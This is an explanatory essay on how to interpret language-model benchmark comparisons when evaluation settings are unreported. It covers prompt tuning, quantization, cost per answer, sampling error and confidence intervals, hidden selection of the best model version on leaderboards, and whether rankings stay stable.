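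Tuning also makes it easy to favour one model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults noticeably changed the ranking. A developer does much the same thing when it optimises the prompt for its own small model and copies a large rival's score from elsewhere.

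An evaluator who tunes prompts on the test questions can bias the comparison even by putting equal effort into each model. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points for a small model and 1 point for a large one. Choosing the best of ten raises the small model's score by about 4.6 points on average and the large model's by 1.5. The gap shrinks by about 3 points, although neither model has improved.

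Results from identical settings show what would happen if a company replaced the model in an existing product and changed nothing else. Results from tuned settings show how well each model could do for a team willing to put the same effort into tuning both. A large company building one product around a small model probably cares more about the tuned results, and someone who switches between models in a chat application cares more about the results from identical settings.

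Many evaluations would do best with a compromise in which each model gets its own chat template, a clear instruction about the answer format and enough tokens to finish, while the questions, scoring rule and number of trials stay the same. On BBQ, this would mean reading the answer letter after the reasoning model has finished. For agents, evaluators also have to choose whether to adapt the scaffold to each model or keep it the same. The compromise still favours models that write a lot, unless the comparison includes the time and money spent on the extra tokens.

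### Total parameters, active parameters and memory

A cutoff such as "under ten billion parameters" is a poor substitute for the constraint that made someone want a small model. If the model has to fit on a phone, the relevant size is the memory for its parameters, which is approximately

$$\text{memory in bytes} \approx \frac{N_{\text{total}} \times b}{8}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one. *Quantization* is a form of compression that lowers $b$ by storing the parameters less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

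*DeepSight* puts both InternLM3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in its small group. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, almost four times as much as InternLM3, but it does less than half the computation per token because only 3 billion of its parameters are active. Which model counts as smaller depends on whether the user is short of memory or processing power.

Compression also allows comparisons at equal memory. Murthy and colleagues tested versions of two Gemma models that each take up 4.7 gigabytes.

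| Test | Gemma 7B, 4 bits | Gemma 2B, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 46.5% | 35.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| BBQ, bias | 48.8% | 31.0% |
| Do-Not-Answer, refusal of harmful questions | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate in judged comparisons | 1.7% | 6.5% |

The larger model, compressed to take up the same space as the smaller one, does better on knowledge and mathematics. The smaller model does better when a judge compares their conversational answers, and slightly better at refusing. Comparing both models at 16 bits would not have helped someone with 5 gigabytes available, because Gemma 7B takes up 16 gigabytes at that precision.

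Murthy and colleagues conclude that compression to 4 bits usually has little effect, but their table has exceptions. TinyLlama declined 53% of requests for private information at 16 bits and 8% at 4 bits. Mistral 7B scored 78.3% on BBQ at 16 bits, 49.7% at 8 bits and 77.6% at 4 bits. Compression alone should not lower the score more at 8 bits than at 4. The 8-bit test may have used a different version of the model or a different prompt format, and a reader could easily mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of compression.

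Losses can be severe below 4 bits. In the same study, LLaVA 1.5 7B, which answers questions about images, averaged 58% on five tests at 4 bits and 13% at 3 bits. Moondream2, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, fell only from 54% to 52%. The survey also cites work in which extreme quantization and *pruning* (removing parts of a model) significantly affected trustworthiness. A score for the original model is weak evidence about a heavily compressed copy.

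The same applies to further training, which companies often use to specialise small models. After Paramkusham trained Gemma 2 2B on medical questions, the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 11.8%, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 53.1% to 46.2%. But Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points on TruthfulQA after training on legal or financial texts. A company that plans to adapt a small model needs to compare the adapted version with the large one.

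### Equal cost per answer

A small model costs less per token, but it may need more tokens. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. If we ignore the prompt and the additional work that long texts require, an answer of $T$ tokens costs about

$$C \approx 2N_{\text{active}}T$$

A reasoning model with 3 billion active parameters that writes 20,000 tokens uses about 120 trillion operations. A model with 30 billion active parameters that answers in 1,000 tokens uses about 60 trillion, so the smaller model uses twice as much compute per answer. A table that lists only parameters and accuracy would make the smaller model look more efficient.

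Murthy and colleagues saw a similar effect on an iPhone 14. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, TinyLlama produced 28 tokens per second and Phi-2, which has more than twice as many parameters, produced 13. Phi-2 still finished sooner, averaging 5.0 seconds to TinyLlama's 6.3, because its answers were much shorter. The speeds and times imply about 24 tokens per answer for Phi-2 and 88 for TinyLlama. When summarising news articles, TinyLlama took half as long as Phi-2.

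One model can also be faster on a task while another uses less energy and memory. TinyLlama was slower on HotpotQA but drained the battery by 5.4% instead of 9.3% and used about 1 gigabyte less memory. A phone maker might therefore choose it even though users would wait longer.

An evaluator can also spend the savings from a small model on more attempts. Suppose a small model solves a programming task 20% of the time, a large one solves it 70% of the time, and ten attempts by the small model cost as much as one by the large one. If the attempts are independent and automatic tests can identify a correct solution, the small model succeeds 89% of the time for the same money. Without such tests, the large model is the better choice.

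## What can be concluded when settings are missing

A reader with two published scores and no settings can still work out how large a lead must be to count as evidence about the models. To do this, the reader needs the number of questions, which is usually public, and a judgement about how much the missing settings could have changed each score.

### What a published gap contains

Suppose one evaluator ran model A under settings $a$, another ran model B under settings $b$, and a buyer wants to know how the two would compare under common settings $c$. Let $S_A(a)$ be the score A would get under settings $a$ with an unlimited supply of similar questions, and let $e_A$ be the error that comes from using a limited number. The published gap $G$ is then $S_A(a) + e_A - S_B(b) - e_B$. Adding and subtracting each model's score under $c$ gives

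$$G = \underbrace{S_A(c)-S_B(c)}_{\text{gap under common settings}} + \underbrace{[S_A(a)-S_A(c)]}_{\text{effect of A's settings}} - \underbrace{[S_B(b)-S_B(c)]}_{\text{effect of B's settings}} + \underbrace{e_A-e_B}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

A buyer comparing two models wants to know how much their scores differ under the same settings. Adding questions to the benchmark reduces only the sampling error. If a prompt helps model A, it also helps on the added questions, so its effect remains in the average score.

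OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o compared the model's MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with step-by-step reasoning, with rivals' scores obtained without it. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the rivals' method. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so the reasoning prompt accounts for 1.5 points of GPT-4o's 1.9-point lead. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the 95% margin of error for the difference between these scores is about 0.8 points. The published lead would pass a significance test, but the remaining 0.4 points would not.

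### Sampling error and unknown settings together

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share $s$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 2.8 points. The gap between two such scores from independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, or 4.0 points, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 7.9 points.

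Suppose the unknown settings could have moved each score by up to 3 points from its value under $c$. In the worst case, they raised A's score by 3 points and lowered B's by 3, so the margin grows to about 13.9 points. A ten-point lead would be significant if the settings matched, but compatible with no difference if they didn't. The table repeats the calculation for tests of other lengths, with both models again scoring about 80%.

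| Questions | A test of this length | Standard error of one score | 95% margin for the gap | Margin with 3 points per score for settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2025 | 7.3 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| 198 | GPQA-Diamond | 2.8 | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| 1,000 | HLE-Diamond | 1.3 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 12,000 | MMLU-Pro | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Missing settings matter most on large tests, which look the most precise. On a test with 12,000 questions, the settings account for six of the seven points, whereas on a 30-question test, sampling error is so large that the settings hardly change the conclusion.

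Adding the two worst cases gives a pessimistic margin. If the two effects were independent and each was equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and +3 points, the margin on GPQA-Diamond would be about 9.2 points. But a developer that tunes the prompt for its own model and copies a rival's score isn't choosing settings at random, so the worst-case margin is safer for scores from a launch announcement.

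Some charts include error bars, but readers need to check what the bars show. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI developers almost always plot one standard error on each side, so a reader has to roughly double the bars to get a 95% interval. Even the 95% intervals of two models can overlap when the difference between their scores is significant. In the GPQA-Diamond example, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 11.1 points, although any gap above 7.9 points is significant.

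### Corrections for short tests

The usual standard error formula is unreliable on short tests. If a model solves all 30 problems on AIME, its standard error is zero, as though it were certain to solve the next 30 too. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals based on this formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations in which they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

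One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, which is just as easy to compute:

$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 30 correct answers out of 30, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 89% to 100%. For 24 out of 30, it runs from 63% to 90%, while the usual normal approximation gives 66% to 94%.

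Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian comparison for readers who have only the two totals. It initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each model, then updates on the results. If A solves 27 of 30 problems and B solves 24, a ten-point lead, the probability that A is better is only about 85%, even if both evaluators used the same settings.

### Where a bound on settings comes from

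The best source for a bound on a missing setting's effect is an experiment that varies that setting for the same models on the same test. The 3 points used above match Epoch AI's prompt and temperature tests of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, where average scores ranged over 6 points, at least partly because of run-to-run noise. But those tests don't cover a token budget that is too small or a faulty host, and applying their result to another model is extrapolation.

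For a new model, or when even the kind of setting is unknown, any bound on the setting's effect is a guess. A few points may be reasonable for a reworded instruction to a recent chat model, but not for a different scaffold. No modest bound covers a failed run, such as the one where a stop sequence lowered Qwen3.6's score from 85.9% to zero. Readers can sometimes spot such a failure because the score is far below what random guessing would give, or far below the score of an older version of the same model.

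Asking how large the settings effects would have to be to explain the lead is often more honest than giving a bound. If model A leads model B by 20 points on GPQA-Diamond, sampling error could account for 7.9 of them, so the settings would have to account for the other 12 or so, for example by raising A's score by 6 and lowering B's by 6. A reader can then judge whether that is credible for these two models. Effects that both models share don't count towards the 12 points, because a tight budget that lowers both scores by 5 points leaves the gap unchanged.

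### Pairing, clusters and repeated runs

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If $r$ is the correlation between the models' marks, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the margin on GPQA-Diamond falls from 7.9 points to 5.6. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it needs no extra runs, but it does need the marks for each question, which a table of totals doesn't contain. In both columns of the example below, A gets 158 questions right and B gets 150.

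| Questions out of 198 | Models often disagree | Models rarely disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 149 |
| Only A right | 18 | 9 |
| Only B right | 10 | 1 |
| Neither right | 30 | 39 |
| Gap | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 95% margin, paired | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |

The four-point lead is statistically significant only if the models rarely disagree. A reader who has only the totals would calculate a margin of error of 8.2 points and couldn't tell which column applies.

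Related questions make a test less precise than its length suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Using real results for Anthropic models, Miller found that allowing for these clusters raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34. The increase was smaller on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, but still enough to change a conclusion. In Miller's example, two invented models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gives a margin of about 2.5 points, so the 2.7-point gap looks significant. Comparing the models question by question and allowing for clusters gives a margin of 3.4 points, so the gap isn't significant. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the formula adjusted for clusters gives intervals that are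 too narrow when the test is short.

Repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's answers, which *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* traces to sampling, hardware and the test environment, among other causes. If $x$ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly and it attempts each question $K$ times, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

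Running each question more times reduces only the part of the variance that is divided by $K$, the number of runs per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the real difference between two models must be about 13 points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it with one run per question, or about 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited runs would lower this only to 6.6 points. Running a 30-problem test 64 times can establish which model does better on those 30 problems, but it provides less evidence about other problems than running 1,920 different problems once.

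Miller also estimates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,000 questions, assuming no noise in the answers themselves. With the noise from the previous example and one run per question, the number rises to about 3,900.

Lowering the temperature isn't a good substitute for repeated runs, because it can change the score itself. In one of Miller's examples, the expected score rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature 0.

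### Choosing the best of several variants

A developer may test several versions of a model and publish the best result. If $k$ versions are equally good and their errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score exceeds their true score by an average of $\sigma d_k$, where $d_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. On GPQA-Diamond, with a standard error of 2.8 points, the excess is about 1.6 points for the best of two versions, 4.4 for the best of ten and 5.7 for the best of 27.

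Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the best-scoring version inflates the score less than if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so at a correlation of 0.5 the best of ten scores is about 3.1 points too high. Testing the winner on new questions would remove this bias. Rerunning it on the same questions would remove only the part due to run-to-run noise, because those questions may also happen to suit the winner.

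A full record of evaluation settings doesn't show whether a developer tested several versions and reported only the best one. A developer who tested ten could publish the prompt, temperature and token budget for the highest-scoring version without mentioning the other nine.

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, LMArena's voting site, which uses a statistical model to turn votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the site.

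In the paper's test of how much noise there is to exploit, two identical copies of a Cohere model got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the effect of choosing the best version, but its results are inconsistent. The text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, while a summary box gives about 100 points for ten.

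LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread between versions that the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for.

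LMArena is right about the simulation and about the effect of new votes. If a version wins on its first 2,000 votes and then collects another 2,000, half of the original luck remains in its rating. But overlapping margins don't refute the criticism, because choosing the highest-rated version favors those whose ratings were raised by luck. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 21 points too high on the day of the announcement, when most people read the score.

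LMArena planned to mark a company's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only if the company had tested more than ten model versions in parallel. Willison objected that LMArena's first reply had not addressed the central issue, that companies could leave their other scores unpublished. Those scores would have helped outsiders judge how good a company's models usually were.

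Some of a winner's advantage may be real, because the versions differ and voters may prefer one of them. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. However, a version chosen to please the site's voters may not be better for other uses. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the site.

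On ordinary benchmarks, outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden versions there could be for a published lead to remain statistically significant. A simple method, valid for any correlation between versions, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of versions. The top model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors, and a lead at least that large has a probability of 0.45% if there is no real difference. The lead therefore remains significant with up to 11 versions. Accounting for the similarity between versions raises the limit to 13–17 under the correlations Yang and Chen consider most relevant, though a more cautious calculation lowers it to 8.

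Most leads between neighbouring models on that leaderboard aren't statistically significant even before this correction for hidden versions. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbours from different developers and found a median lead of 0.17 standard errors, with only three leads significant. Neighbours have the closest scores, so the result doesn't cast doubt on a lead over a model 100 places lower.

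### Whether rankings survive when scores don't

If unreported settings distort models' scores but not their order, a reader could still trust the ranking. Moritz Hardt makes the best case for this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. During the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition models on a benchmark called ImageNet. The models' accuracy changed on other datasets, but those that did better on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere too. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main models on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

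Models can keep the same ranking when their scores change if the new conditions change every score by the same increasing function. If a harder dataset turns 80% into 70% and 60% into 55%, the order stays the same. This argument doesn't apply when model A ran under settings $a$ and model B under settings $b$, because each score then changes by a different function. Hardt's evidence therefore gives some reason to trust the ranking in a table from one evaluator who ran every model the same way, even if the evaluator never published the settings. It gives much less reason to trust a ranking compiled from several developers' announcements.

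Hardt qualifies the argument when applying it to today's language models. He writes that the stability of rankings does not carry over to benchmarks that combine many tasks, and that some models have had more practice than others at a test's kind of task. To correct for unequal practice, he proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With this training, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of pairs in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%.

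A theoretical argument also supports training before testing. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models developers as competitors who each choose how much to train for a benchmark. It proves that this competition has no Nash equilibrium under current benchmarks, where a Nash equilibrium is a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, training before testing creates exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

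The choice of training data becomes another evaluation setting. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on four datasets of 1,000 examples each, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. It first uses reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format. The model then answers the test questions repeatedly, and further training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer, without using the answer key. Using a different solved example changed the score by less than a point.

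Wang and Heckel applied their method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had trained further. In the published results, the further-trained models led the original by 27 points on average. Under Wang and Heckel's method, the lead almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage. They attribute the lost lead to familiarity with the task. But the published scores came from different papers, while Wang and Heckel ran the final comparison themselves, so part of the original 27 points may have come from differences in evaluation settings.

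Training models before testing them compares what they could do after tuning, which is useful to a company that plans to tune one. A customer who will use a model as sold needs an ordinary benchmark comparison. Outsiders also often can't train a closed model.

The unstable rankings in Brittlebench and the cybersecurity audit don't necessarily contradict Hardt. The changes in rank include swaps between nearly tied models and shifts caused by repairing failed runs, so neither result shows that a working evaluation procedure often reverses a large lead.

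*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how to check which positions in a ranking are stable. Sarkar ranked eight open models by how consistently they extract the same structure from a prompt when asked several times, then recalculated the ranking on new random samples of the same prompts, drawn with repeats allowed. The last model stayed last in 99% of the samples, and the second-last kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%.

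The lowest places in this table are reliable because the scores there are far apart, not because last places are generally more reliable. The apparent leader had results for only three prompts. Sarkar also found that two reasonable rules for merging repeated measurements gave different scores for four of the eight models. A reader who keeps only the ranks cannot tell a reliable place from an accidental one.

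### Which claims hold up

When all the settings are missing, the easiest claim to defend is that a model with a much higher score on one test is better at that test. If A leads B by 25 points on GPQA-Diamond, differences in settings would have to account for about 17 of those points before sampling error could explain the rest. That is unlikely for two recent models that both produced readable answers. Chan similarly concludes that large gaps are good evidence but that differences in method often outweigh small ones. A may still be better at the test because it saw the questions in training.

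A smaller lead can be just as convincing if the known settings favoured the other model. Suppose A had one attempt at each question, while B got credit if any of five attempts succeeded. B's expected score would be no higher with a single attempt. If everything else matched, A's lead would need to exceed only the sampling margin of 7.9 points, with no allowance for settings. This argument works only when it is certain which way a setting shifts scores. It doesn't work for a lower temperature or an added worked example, because either can help one model and hurt another.

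Agreement between evaluators is useful when the individual leads are too small to be convincing alone. If two models were equally good and five evaluators each independently had an even chance of favouring either, all five would agree only one time in 16. Their settings probably differ, so one unusual prompt is unlikely to explain the agreement. But if they all used the same 198 questions, the favoured model may have been lucky with those questions, and five runs won't correct that. Evaluators who share a harness or copy one another's numbers add even less. This evidence is also rare, since nearly all results in the Evaluation Cards collection have only one reporter.

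The claim with the least support is that one model is better because it narrowly leads in an average score. If two models each score about 80% on AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, the gap between their unweighted means has a sampling margin of error of 5.6 points, and the 30 AIME problems produce 82% of the variance. Yang and Chen found the same imbalance in an average of two tests, where GSM8K had 8.6% of the questions but produced 91% of the variance. The effects of settings partly cancel in an average if they raise some scores and lower others, but a token budget that is too small can lower a reasoning model's score on all four tests. A two-point lead could also disappear if the tests were weighted differently.

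Some useful claims don't require a comparison. A high score shows that the model can reach roughly that level under at least one set of conditions, provided it didn't memorise the answers and the developer didn't pick a lucky run. A low score with unknown settings is much weaker evidence of what a model can't do, because a bad prompt or a small token budget may have caused it. When the test is an attack on the model's safeguards, the unfavourable result is the stronger evidence. Harmful answers prove that the model can produce them, while a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak.

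### What a rerun under common settings adds

In a common-settings comparison, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the same, so both settings effects disappear from the decomposition. The evaluator can also save the marks for each question and run a paired test. On GPQA-Diamond, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, these two improvements reduce the margin from 13.9 points to 5.6. An eight-point lead exceeds that margin, but confirming a two-point lead would require more questions.

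Running both models under two or three sensible procedures is better than rerunning them under one, because a single rerun can't show whether the result depends on the procedure. Even identical settings may favour one model, as when a small model is given a prompt that suits large ones. If A leads by 9 points with a short prompt and by 8 with worked examples, the choice of prompt hardly matters to the buyer. If A leads under one procedure and B under another, and the change is larger than chance would explain, then which model is better on the test depends on the procedure, and the buyer should rely on the procedure closest to the intended use.

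A rerun doesn't show which settings produced the original scores. An evaluator may find settings that reproduce a published number, as Biderman and colleagues did for ARC, but a different combination might produce the same number. A rerun on the same questions also leaves in place any train-test overlap and some of the luck that helped a developer's chosen version win. Testing on new questions of the same kind would help with both.

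Four of the eight models in Sarkar's study became unavailable through the service within ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can repeat the study as designed. Saved answers would let a later evaluator rescore a withdrawn model under a new rule, but not test it with a new prompt or a larger token budget.
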